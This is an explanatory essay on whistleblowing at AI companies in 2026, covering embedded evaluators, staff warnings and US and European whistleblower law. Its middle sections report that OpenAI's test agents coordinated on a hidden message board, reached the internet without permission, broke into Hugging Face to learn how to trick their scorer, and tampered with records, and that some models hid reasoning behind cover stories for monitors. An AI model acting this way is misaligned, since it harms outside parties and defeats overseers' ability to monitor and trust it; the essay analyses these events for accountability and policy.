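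The dismissals also look odd in light of the unilateralist's curse, because showing a draft to three knowledgeable people and asking for criticism is close to what Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend. If companies punish employees for consulting outsiders in private, the employees still willing to disclose anything will be those who consult nobody.

### Outsiders with permission

A company can arrange a second opinion itself by letting independent evaluators see confidential material under agreed terms. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI let METR staff and a Redwood Research employee working for METR spend six days in its offices, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*. Longer-lasting arrangements followed.

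In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff "employee-like access", including office space, hardware and internal tools. *An update on independent evaluators* compares them to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI had promised in its statement on the dismissals to bring in outside assessors. In mid-November it named four in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research and METR test models for dangerous behaviour, and Transluce and Goodfire build tools for studying what happens inside them. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

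Employees have much less need to leak when outside evaluators have access to a company's confidential information. An employee who worries about a skipped test can, if the rules allow it, show the relevant memo to an evaluator who understands it and has a duty to keep the company's secrets. If the worry is mistaken, checking it takes only an afternoon. Having several evaluators also makes it less likely that everyone will miss or excuse the same problem.

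Anthropic told its staff not to share model architectures with METR, because such information has a high risk of leaking. The exclusion protects the technical information a rival would most want. But Korbak, Balesni and Wang had been warning OpenAI about new architectures that could make models more capable and harder to monitor. An evaluator that cannot examine a model's design may have to take the company's word on whether humans can still follow the model's reasoning.

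Redaction poses a similar problem because the company decides what is confidential and has commercial reasons to define that broadly. METR has said that OpenAI redacted some of the findings from an earlier pilot, just as Anthropic blacked out the causes of its accelerating progress. An evaluator who thinks a redaction hides a serious danger faces much the same choice as an employee with a confidentiality agreement, although METR can at least tell the public that something is missing.

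## Warnings from staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, 2026

Some people at OpenAI and Anthropic took their worries to the public before the longer-lasting arrangements with evaluators began in October and November 2026. Within three months, a researcher resigned in a series of posts that drew more than 100 million views, the New York Times reported on internal emails from OpenAI, and Axios published the fears of more than two dozen unnamed sources. The people behind all three disclosures feared that companies were building models they could not reliably control, but they gave readers very different amounts of evidence to check.

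### Emails from before the Hugging Face attack

The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, followed weeks of warning signs. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) and *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios) describe the sequence of events, based mostly on a report OpenAI published in August.

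| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags suspicious activity; staff on call trace it to the message board and let the test continue |
| 8 July | The main attack begins, and it peaks from 11 to 13 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
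| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask about its own data |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible, and says so publicly the next day |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its report, alongside an analysis by METR and Redwood Research |

METR and Redwood counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, of which 700 joined the attack. The agents had already worked out how to produce answers to their test. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so they could trick it into accepting those answers.

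By the end of August, the public knew that OpenAI had missed several warnings from its own systems. The company conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In September the New York Times reported, in an article that DT Next reprinted, that two employees had also warned top executives by email months before the attack because they thought OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The two employees, who did not have permission to talk to the press, told the paper that the company added no security measures. They also said that colleagues had raised similar concerns for months, and that managers brushed these aside or acted on them too slowly.

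OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company took security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting safety issues. He added that it had slowed some of its AI development and was strengthening security in research and testing. The reply, as the Times reported it, did not dispute the emails. Pointing to internal channels also does not address the complaint, since these employees had reached top executives and received an answer.

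The two employees had warned of something close to what went wrong. OpenAI's monitoring did not alert the researchers running the test to what their agents were doing, and the company learned of its part in the break-in about a week after the worst of it. Nobody can show that the measures the two employees wanted would have stopped the attack. But on-call staff looked at the message board on 27 June and decided to carry on, and they might have decided differently if the company had taken the emails more seriously.

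### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had left Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model acquires most of its knowledge from huge amounts of data. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* that he thought OpenAI's staff had not taken in the stakes, while Anthropic's staff understood them but were "locked in a race to get there first". Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race* reports that he also claimed many executives and senior researchers voice fears in private that they tone down for the press. The remedies he proposed included agreements between rival companies on the pace of development and a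 temporary ban on some advances.

He released no documents, but he did give up equity. In Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, he explained that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity there would have vested. Leaving early is good evidence that he meant what he wrote. He still owned equity in OpenAI, so criticizing that company also went against his own interests. These sacrifices don't make his forecast more likely to be right, since people also make large sacrifices for mistaken beliefs.

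Coxon's colleagues did more for his credibility. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He believed the company was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for controlling superintelligent AI. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, added that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. A third safety researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", according to Lichtenberg's *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026). Even the chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, according to paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026).

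Some critics objected to the lack of evidence. Forlini (2026) complained in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* that Coxon offered no emails, screenshots or examples of leaders ignoring a warning, and named no project that anyone could shut down. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz thought such vagueness would spread fear and produce terrible policy. Ian Krietzberg of Puck News argued that Coxon was not blowing the whistle, because he had revealed no non-public information about the practices that worried him.

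Krietzberg is nearly right. Executives' private remarks are non-public, and a contract that covers every non-public fact about a company might forbid an employee to repeat them. But Coxon did not attribute the remarks to any particular person, and Hubinger then said much the same under his own name.

People who demand screenshots also assume that Coxon had seen something he could document. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He feared that the pressure to race would lead companies to cut corners later, which no email can prove. If he was being candid, the honest course was to warn without documents, but the statement that "neither company is acting responsibly" then went beyond what he could show about the present.

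Other critics thought Coxon was wrong about the danger. Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, accepted that Coxon was sincere but considered complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing. He worries more about cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and about biological risks. Lambert also thinks that life inside these companies distorts people's judgement. If he is right, the support from Coxon's colleagues is weaker evidence, because they share the same surroundings. He also pointed out that Coxon had arranged an exclusive story with the Wall Street Journal before posting, which Lambert considered normal practice.

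Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, doubts that agents built on language models can become superintelligent by themselves. He thinks the danger comes from one narrow kind of system, an agent with hacking tools, few safety checks and days to run unsupervised, and that companies could stop building it without losing much revenue. Newport disagrees with Coxon's diagnosis, but he also thinks the companies are behaving recklessly. Skeptics who see warnings of doom as advertising would find Coxon's warning harder to explain. He denied that the fears were a "marketing stunt", according to Huamani (2026) in *Gambling with our lives*, and he had just given up his stake in the company that such a stunt would have helped.

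His warning drew 100 million views, according to Lichtenberg, compared with 6.1 million for Jan Leike's similar post in 2024 and roughly 1 million for Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026. Lichtenberg attributes the difference partly to voters having turned against data centres in the meantime. He also cites Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the number of views is not evidence of whether the warning is true.

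### More than two dozen unnamed sources

On 24 November Axios reported that many employees at both companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be released safely. According to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), the sources described models that were difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some models hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. The companies were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Some employees feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and several thought executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

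Much of this fits what was already public. OpenAI's agents had tampered with records of their own actions during the Hugging Face attack, so it is plausible that a model would write a cover story. But the article named no model that had done so and gave no test result, date or description of a particular failure. The one researcher it quoted at length described what would happen if companies kept making models smarter than people.

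The number of sources is also weak evidence of how many employees thought the newest models too dangerous to release. Suppose the two companies employ 10,000 people between them. A reporter could find two dozen sources whether 1% of those employees, or 100 people, held that view or 60% did. Some of the sources were also from outside the companies. The sources show that some well-placed people hold this view, but not whether "many" means a hundred or several thousand. A better sign of how widely staff share such worries is the letter of July 2026, in which more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support tools for slowing AI development. Those employees were writing about the pace of the whole industry, though, and did not claim that any particular model was unsafe.

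The sources had good reason to stay anonymous, since OpenAI had fired three researchers over alleged leaks less than two months earlier. Anonymity made their claims harder to check, but it doesn't explain the article's lack of detail. An anonymous source can still describe a failed test, although if only five people saw the test, the company would soon identify the source.

Neither company denied the report. OpenAI told Axios it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and said the company had delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security. The spokesperson's answer was a partial concession, because the Hugging Face attack came from models still being tested, mainly one that OpenAI had never released.

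Lawmakers reacted within a day. Mills (2026), in *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter*, reported that Senator Brian Schatz called it indefensible to leave the matter until the following year and that Senator Bernie Sanders wanted Congress to pause advanced AI development immediately. Sanders already held this position before the Axios article, having promised a bill for such a pause in response to Coxon in September. Senator Mark Kelly asked for independent examiners inside the companies. Both companies had announced similar arrangements that autumn, but these were voluntary and on terms the companies had agreed to.

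Representative Greg Casar made the most useful suggestion, that Americans should hear from these employees directly, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. In a congressional hearing, members could question them under oath about which model had hidden its reasoning and who had seen it do so. A committee can also demand the test results. The employees would lose their anonymity, at least to the committee, and some would probably decline to testify.

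### What the emails added

The OpenAI emails are more valuable than the general statements of colleagues who described the same neglect, mainly because they were written in the spring, before the Hugging Face attack in July. After a disaster, people often remember being more worried than they were. A researcher who tells a reporter in September that she saw the attack coming may be exaggerating without knowing it.

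The executives' reply may matter even more than the warning, because it shows that they had read the warning and gives their reason for pressing on. Without a reply, the email would show only that an employee was worried, and a manager could say he never read it. OpenAI's August report left room for a more forgiving account, in which staff on call misjudged an alert, but the emails suggest that management chose to put the release date first.

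They also give investigators something to ask for. By late August, Alabama's attorney general had sent OpenAI a subpoena over the attack, and other states had asked the company to preserve its internal documents. A lawyer who knows that such an exchange exists can demand it specifically, as Senator Hawley did with Meta's chatbot rules, but it is harder to write a subpoena based on a general claim that a company is reckless.

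The Times described the emails without giving their full text or exact dates, so readers have to trust its summary. The claim that the company added no safeguards comes from the employees, not the emails. Other messages might show that the executives ordered extra monitoring elsewhere, or had reason to think the existing monitoring was good enough. One advantage of such specific evidence is that OpenAI could respond to it by publishing those messages, if they exist.

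The best kind of evidence also depends on the claim. A single genuine exchange is enough to show that executives once received a warning and put the schedule first. Even a large set of leaked emails is weak evidence of what most employees believe, because the leaker chose which to include. A survey or an open letter is better evidence of that. Interviewers can also ask people to explain themselves, which isn't possible with a document. Coxon, for example, admitted in an interview that he had seen no compromise on safety at Anthropic, which helps readers a good deal in interpreting his posts.

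The 2026 warnings moved the public without documents to support them. Shadrach had expected one insider with proof to persuade more people than hundreds who speculated, but Coxon reached an enormous audience without proof. Forlini's explanation partly supports Shadrach's view. She thinks the public was ready to listen because the Hugging Face attack had given it a concrete example of AI going wrong. If so, the persuasive evidence was already public, and OpenAI and Hugging Face had disclosed it themselves.

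### De George's conditions

Philosophers have tried to say when an employee may go public and when she must. The Ethics Centre, an Australian organisation, describes the conditions of the business ethicist Richard De George as the field's standard framework. There are five:

1. The firm's product or policy will do serious and considerable harm to employees or the public.
2. The employee has reported the threat to her immediate superior and made her moral concern clear.
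3. If the superior does nothing effective, she has exhausted the other procedures inside the firm, going up to the board if necessary.
4. She has documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that she is right.
5. She has good reason to think that going public will bring about the necessary change, and the chance of success is worth the risk to her.

De George thinks she may go public if the first three conditions hold, and has a duty to if all five do. Some summaries blur this distinction. The business ethics blog Ethics Sage, for example, presents all five as conditions for permission. On that reading, Coxon did wrong by speaking without documents. That standard seems far too strict for someone who didn't break into anything, leaked no files and mostly gave his opinion.

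The OpenAI emails meet De George's first condition only if one counts possible future harm. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private collections of code. That is serious for the company, but De George had dangers to life in mind, such as a car whose fuel tank catches fire. The July attack was also over by September. The case for telling the Times was that the same haste could let a more capable model do something worse, for example to a hospital.

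The employees did more than the second condition requires, since they went past their immediate superiors to top executives. It is less clear whether they met the third, because the Times did not report whether they had approached OpenAI's board, which has had a safety and security committee since 2024. A strict reader of De George would want them to try the board. They might reply that Leopold Aschenbrenner says he received a formal warning for sending board members a memo about security, and that employees should not have to exhaust a procedure that gets people punished.

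According to EBSCO's research guide, experts generally think employees should report internally first unless there is immediate danger or a risk that the employer will use the warning to hide evidence. Neither exception clearly applied in the spring. Nobody outside OpenAI's test environment was yet in danger, as far as the employees could have known, and a complaint about monitoring gave executives no obvious evidence to hide.

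A deadline, such as the thirty days Saunders suggested, would help more than these exceptions. The two employees wrote months before the attack, so a thirty-day deadline would have passed before 8 July. They could then have gone to a regulator or the press while the tests were still under way.

But probably no one would have listened. Before the attack, the emails would have shown two employees disagreeing with executives about how closely to watch some software, and an impartial observer might well have sided with the executives. The emails became convincing evidence only after the attack, when they could no longer prevent it. Under De George's fourth condition, therefore, a duty to speak tends to arise only after the first disaster, at least for dangers that nobody has seen before. The team that noticed agents on the internet in May had much better evidence than a general worry about monitoring.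 If its members had shared that evidence with the two employees, the case for going outside the company in June would have been far stronger.

The rule about internal channels hardly makes sense for Coxon, because he objected to the race between companies. A manager cannot fix that, and his chief executive largely agreed with him.

In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) examined 30 cases from 1978 to 2020, drawn at random from public lists of well-known whistleblowers. Fifteen whistleblowers first reported inside the organisation and fifteen outside it, but at least 83% made their last report outside. Beri and Baker interpret this as a shift towards more independent recipients as earlier attempts fail. The OpenAI emails follow the same path, from executives to a newspaper.

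The even split seems to conflict with the account of the journalist quoted by Transformer, whose sources had almost all tried an official channel before approaching the media. The two can both be right, because an outside report may go to a regulator, which is also an official channel. The sample is also small. Even if its thirty cases were representative of all whistleblowers, the true share who start internally could easily be anywhere from a third to two thirds, because of chance alone.

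The sample doesn't represent all whistleblowers, as Beri and Baker acknowledge. It contains only famous cases in which the report got through. It leaves out employees whose managers fixed the problem promptly, so the study cannot show how often internal reporting works. It does show what discourages people who eventually speak. In at least 40% of cases the whistleblower doubted that anyone would act on the report, and in at least 43% fear of retaliation was a deterrent. The fear was reasonable, since employers retaliated in at least 57% of cases.

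### Bok on fairness

De George's conditions mostly concern the danger and the procedure. The philosopher Sissela Bok, in *Whistleblowing and Professional Responsibility* (1980), pays more attention to the people accused. Bok says a whistleblower dissents, breaks loyalty and accuses someone, and that each act brings an obligation. As a dissenter, she must get her facts right and judge how serious and how close the danger is. Because she is breaking loyalty, she should go outside the organization only if there is no time or no better route. And she owes fairness to those she accuses, which means making specific charges, accepting responsibility for them openly where she can, and examining her motives honestly.

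The OpenAI emails do well on accuracy, and the employees had tried another route first. Bok would count their public anonymity against them, though she accepts that anonymity is sometimes the only safe option. In this case it hid them from readers more than from OpenAI, because the executives who had answered the emails knew who had sent them.

Coxon accepted responsibility as openly as anyone could, but his accusation falls short. Bok thought that risks far in the future are neither immediate enough to justify an alarm nor closely enough connected to particular people to justify accusing them. Coxon would answer that the end of the decade is not far off. But he still accused two whole companies of irresponsibility without describing a specific decision for them to defend. The Axios sources have the same problem, only worse, because an executive can only deny an unnamed person's charge of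 being "out of touch."

Bok asked about whistleblowers' motives, which are often mixed in practice. Beri and Baker found a moral motive in at least 87% of their cases, and tried to correct for the temptation to claim one. They found a grudge in at least a third of the cases and a financial motive in 27%. Many whistleblowers therefore wanted both to stop a wrong and to retaliate against someone. Much wrongdoing would stay hidden if only people with pure motives could speak.

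Motive matters most when readers have only the speaker's word. An embittered employee's account of a meeting deserves some suspicion, but a genuine email has the same content whoever hands it over. A grudge can still affect which emails the source selects, so a reporter should ask what else is in the thread.

### Davis on complicity

In *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (1996), the philosopher Michael Davis argued that the standard account conflicts with what actual whistleblowers do. It treats whistleblowing as a way to prevent harm without much personal sacrifice, yet whistleblowers often ruin their careers, often reveal wrongs that injure nobody physically, and often fail to prevent anything. Defenders of De George reply that Davis misreads both the theory and the famous cases. But Davis's point about failure has some force here, since De George's fifth condition excuses almost anyone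 who doubts that publicity will work.

Davis's alternative rests on the employee's own part in the wrong. She must reveal what she knows if she learned it through her work for an organisation she joined voluntarily, believes the organisation is doing something seriously wrong, and believes her work will contribute to that wrong unless she speaks out. Those beliefs must be justified and true. She does not have to expect success or show that anyone will be hurt.

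Under Davis's theory, whether the people who wrote the OpenAI emails had a duty to speak depends largely on their jobs, which the Times did not report. Someone who ran the poorly monitored tests was helping to create the danger, and would have a duty to speak if rushing those tests was a serious wrong. A colleague in accounts who saw the emails would have no such duty, although she knew just as much. That seems a strange result if the danger is grave, because the people at risk need the warning whether or not the person who could give it helped create the danger.

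Internal reporting is not a separate requirement in Davis's theory, but it can remove the duty to disclose. If telling a manager would stop the wrong, an employee who does so no longer contributes to it by staying silent in public. Once the executives had replied that the tests must go ahead, internal reporting no longer offered this alternative to going public. Davis's theory therefore produces a duty to disclose sooner than De George's, because it does not require going to the board as well or waiting until the attack makes the evidence convincing.

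Coxon's appeal to other researchers was close to an argument from complicity. He asked whether they wanted to start training a superintelligent system without rigorously understanding its mind, and whether it was good enough to carry on because somebody else would do it anyway. His own work on pretraining had contributed about as directly as any job could. But Davis requires the belief in wrongdoing to be true as well as sincere, and nobody can yet establish its truth when the catastrophe is forecast for 2030. The people who wrote the emails need to establish only a much smaller claim, that OpenAI tested dangerous models without monitoring them properly, and the company's own report largely confirms it.

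Resigning does not obviously fulfill the duty. A researcher who leaves quietly stops contributing to the next model, but her earlier work remains in the company's existing models.

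## Laws on going public: California, Washington and Europe

Under Davis's theory, an employee can have a duty to tell the public what she knows. If her employer fires her for it, her legal position depends mostly on whom she told, because laws against retaliation list the people to whom a worker may report. In the United States, these usually include regulators, legislators and the worker's own managers, but almost never reporters.

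Suppose an engineer in San Francisco shows a reporter the memo about the skipped safety test. The newspaper runs the story, and the company identifies her as the source and fires her. Few leakers would have a better claim to protection, because the memo is genuine, she took nothing else, and nobody paid her.

### What American law already covers

The United States has no general law protecting whistleblowers in private companies. Congress has passed laws for one industry or one kind of wrongdoing at a time, often after a scandal. The laws AI company staff are most likely to need cover investor fraud.

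The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars publicly traded companies from punishing employees for reporting suspected shareholder fraud. *Tides v. Boeing* (2011) concerned two auditors whom Boeing fired for breaking its rules on talking to the media after they told a Seattle newspaper that the company's controls over its computer systems were weak. The auditors argued that telling a reporter was a way of informing the authorities, since a newspaper story may well reach Congress or a regulator. The federal appeals court that covers California rejected this argument. The Act protects only reports to federal agencies, members and committees of Congress, and people inside the company with authority over the worker or the problem, and that list would mean little if it also covered anyone who might pass the information on.

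The Supreme Court read a later law, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, just as strictly in *Digital Realty v. Somers* (2018). The act lets whistleblowers who suffer retaliation go directly to court and recover double back pay. Paul Somers, a vice president at a property company, lost his job after reporting suspected securities violations to senior managers. The justices ruled unanimously that he could not sue under Dodd-Frank because he had never contacted the SEC. The same rule excludes an employee who has spoken only to a newspaper.

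Sarbanes-Oxley protects employees of Meta and of Google's parent, Alphabet, because those companies' shares trade publicly. Staff of a private developer would gain the same protection if the company listed its shares. The Supreme Court has extended Sarbanes-Oxley to people who work for a listed company's contractors, as Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) point out in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. A listed company also makes more statements to investors that might turn out to be false. If its annual report claimed that it tests every model before release, the engineer could take the memo to a manager, the SEC or a member of Congress as evidence of fraud, but she would still have no right to show it to a reporter.

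US law makes some exceptions for employees who go to the press. In 1982 a federal court in Kansas held that workplace safety law protected an employee who had talked to a newspaper about hazards on the job. The largest exception covers federal employees. The law protecting them generally doesn't restrict whom they can tell, as long as the information isn't classified and no statute forbids its release. The government fired Teresa Chambers, the chief of the US Park Police, after she told the Washington Post in 2003 that staff shortages were making parks and parkways around the capital less safe. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), a federal appeals court held that she had disclosed a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, and she got her job back the following year.

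A rule that lets employees disclose information directly to the public is nearly unprecedented in US private industry, but Chambers shows that American judges already know how to handle one. Gitau and colleagues go further and call such a rule unprecedented in the US.

### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, was the first American law with whistleblower protections specifically for AI workers. It took effect in January 2026 and applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which only the largest developers do.

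Its special protections cover employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such an employee may report to:

- the state attorney general
- a federal authority
- a person with authority over her
- another covered employee with the authority to investigate or correct the problem

The press and the public are not on the list, so SB 53 would not protect the engineer for what she did.

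SB 53 would have protected her if she had taken the memo to the attorney general. The law protects reports of a specific and substantial danger arising from a "catastrophic risk", defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. A danger of killing thirty people would not qualify. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes this threshold as the limit of what SB 53 protects.

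But SB 53 also protects reports that a developer has violated the act itself, however small the danger. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. If the framework included the skipped test, the company broke the law by skipping it. The engineer therefore has a legal violation to report, which she probably would not have had before SB 53. This also brings her closer to qualifying for the federal immunity for giving trade secrets to officials in confidence.

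A colleague who trains models and has no responsibility for safety could report the skipped test too. An older California law, Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, lets any employee report a suspected legal violation to a government agency or a manager, and SB 53 leaves that right intact. But the colleague has no protection for reporting a danger that breaks no law. Transformer notes that SB 1047, the bill Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, defined employees more broadly and set lower thresholds for what they could disclose.

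Going to the attorney general first would not make a later leak safe. Suppose the engineer reports the skipped test in March, shows the memo to a reporter in April, and loses her job in May. She has to show that the March report probably contributed to her dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired her anyway for legitimate and independent reasons. That is hard to prove, but the April leak makes it much easier, especially if the company has fired other people for similar leaks.

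SB 53 is more generous to employees who stay within its reporting channels. Large developers must provide an anonymous way to report internally, update the employee monthly on the investigation, and share reports with officers and directors at least quarterly. These requirements meet part of what *A Right to Warn* requested in 2024. A judge can grant temporary relief while a retaliation case continues, and must consider whether the company's conduct would frighten colleagues into silence. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) also credits the law for making companies post notices of these rights at work.

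However, the public may never learn what an employee reported. SB 53 exempts these reports from California's public records law. The attorney general may pass them to legislators, the governor or federal officials, and from 2027 must publish an aggregated, anonymised annual summary. There are good reasons to keep the reports confidential, since one might describe a weakness that an attacker could use. But a summary published next year doesn't help an employee who thinks the model's users need to know about the skipped test this month.

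### Devin Kim's suit against xAI

Even employees who speak only to their managers may struggle to prove retaliation. In June 2026 Devin Kim, a former engineer at Elon Musk's company xAI, sued the company in a California state court. According to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026), Kim alleges that he repeatedly complained to supervisors that xAI was not prioritizing safety in developing its chatbot, Grok. He says xAI fired him in September 2025, before he was due to give its leaders a presentation on safety.

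SB 53 came too late for Kim, since Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025 and it took effect in January 2026. Under Section 1102.5, Kim would have to show that he had reasonable cause to believe he was reporting a breach of the law. A complaint that the company was neglecting safety may not be enough, but a complaint that a feature produced illegal images probably would be. His claim could depend on what he told his supervisors and whether he put it in writing.

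The parties would then argue about motive. California presumes retaliation when a company punishes an employee within 90 days of a protected complaint, but the company can rebut the presumption with another explanation, such as poor performance or a reorganisation. Lawyers on both sides would look at performance reviews from before the complaints, whether the decision-maker knew about the complaints, and how the company treated similar employees who had not complained.

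Months after Kim left, people around the world used Grok to undress real people in images without their consent, which caused an enormous public outcry. This makes general worry about Grok's safety look reasonable, but it is not evidence of why xAI fired him.

The employer of the engineer who showed the memo to a reporter doesn't need a pretext for firing her. It can admit that it fired her for talking to the press, which is a defence under California's statutes.

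### The bill before Congress

The main federal proposal is the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Republican senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with sponsors from both parties. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors at any company, whatever their jobs. It would protect their reports to regulators, law enforcement, members of Congress, supervisors, and others at the company with the authority to act. It would not protect disclosures to the press, so it would not save the engineer's job.

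The bill lets people report more than SB 53 does, including any violation of federal law connected with AI and security lapses that might let someone steal an advanced system. The security provision would apply to the memo that Leopold Aschenbrenner sent to members of OpenAI's board. The bill also covers a company's failure to "appropriately respond" to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, and nobody has to show that fifty people might die.

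The phrase about danger comes from the law that protected Teresa Chambers. Courts applying it consider how likely the harm is, how soon it might happen and how bad it would be. A report that a model gives working instructions for making a nerve agent would describe a specific danger, but a forecast that AI might kill everyone by 2030 might not. Iskander Haykel of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, told Transformer that a public health standard might not clearly cover more exotic risks, such as AI that is unusually good at persuasion.

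The requirement that the company failed to respond appropriately is new in federal whistleblower law, and Gitau and colleagues want Congress to delete it. They argue that an employee would have to show both the danger and the inadequacy of the response, and that an employer could point to any response, however cosmetic. This slightly overstates the burden, because the bill protects an employee who reasonably believes that the company's response was inadequate, even if she is wrong. But the objection is stronger in the engineer's case. If her team ran an equivalent test a week later, the company would call that an appropriate response and argue that no reasonable person could think otherwise. She couldn't rely on the breach of SB 53 under the bill, because the only legal violations it covers are federal ones.

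A worker who won would get her job back, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs. She would complain first to the Department of Labor, and could go to a federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. No contract could waive these rights or force her into private arbitration. It is less clear whether back pay includes unvested equity. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put median pay for Anthropic's engineers at about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity, so including equity could matter more to her than doubling the back pay. They also note that the bill leaves out staff of independent evaluators such as METR, who may see a developer's failures but do not work for it.

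Grassley has tried two shortcuts to get the bill passed. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. By mid-October the House had passed its version of the defence bill and a Senate committee had passed another (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). In late September Grassley also sought unanimous consent, which lets the Senate pass a bill without a recorded vote if no senator objects. That failed, and the whistleblower bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

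The whistleblower bill had still not become law in early December. Even the defence bill faced an uncertain future after the midterm elections, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). The new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), and bills not passed by then lapse. A sponsor could reintroduce the whistleblower bill. The Democrats' victory in November probably doesn't hurt its chances, because its supporters include members of both parties.

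Another proposal could remove some of the protection California law provides. The draft Great American AI Act, a 269-page package from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, includes whistleblower protections. Sayidali and colleagues think it gets many of the basics right, though they consider Grassley's bill stronger. The draft would also override some state AI laws. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that the draft has since been split into eleven bills, and that Trahan's office expected federal rules to replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. The engineer's right to report the skipped test depends heavily on SB 53's rule that a company must follow its own framework. If Congress displaced that rule without an equivalent, the conduct described in the memo might again be legal.

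### Europe's conditions for going public

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects some workers who go to the press. It requires each member state to protect people, including contractors, job applicants and former staff, who report breaches of EU law in listed areas. "Breaches" include acts that defeat the purpose of a rule without technically violating it. The person reporting must have reasonable grounds to believe the information is true.

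She may disclose it publicly if she has already reported to a public authority, directly or after reporting internally, and nobody took appropriate action in time. The authority normally has three months to give her feedback, or six in justified cases. She may also go straight to the public in either of two situations:

- She has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may pose an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage.
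- She has reasonable grounds to expect that reporting to the authority would lead to retaliation or have little prospect of success, for example because someone might destroy the evidence or the authority is colluding with the company.

If she meets the conditions, the company cannot hold her liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement or revealing a trade secret, provided she reasonably believed the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. If the company fires her, it has to prove it had other grounds.

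Since 2 August 2026 these protections have applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act. The Act requires companies that sell the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. The European Commission's AI Office had already opened a secure reporting tool in November 2025.

The engineer would have a much better case if she worked in Dublin. If she sent the memo to the AI Office in September and the office took no action, she could show the memo to a reporter by the following spring, and her employer could not lawfully fire her for doing so. If she went to the reporter first, she would need to argue that the danger was imminent or manifest. That argument might succeed if the model was already public and the missing test checked whether the model would help someone make a pathogen, but not if the test measured how often it gives wrong legal advice.

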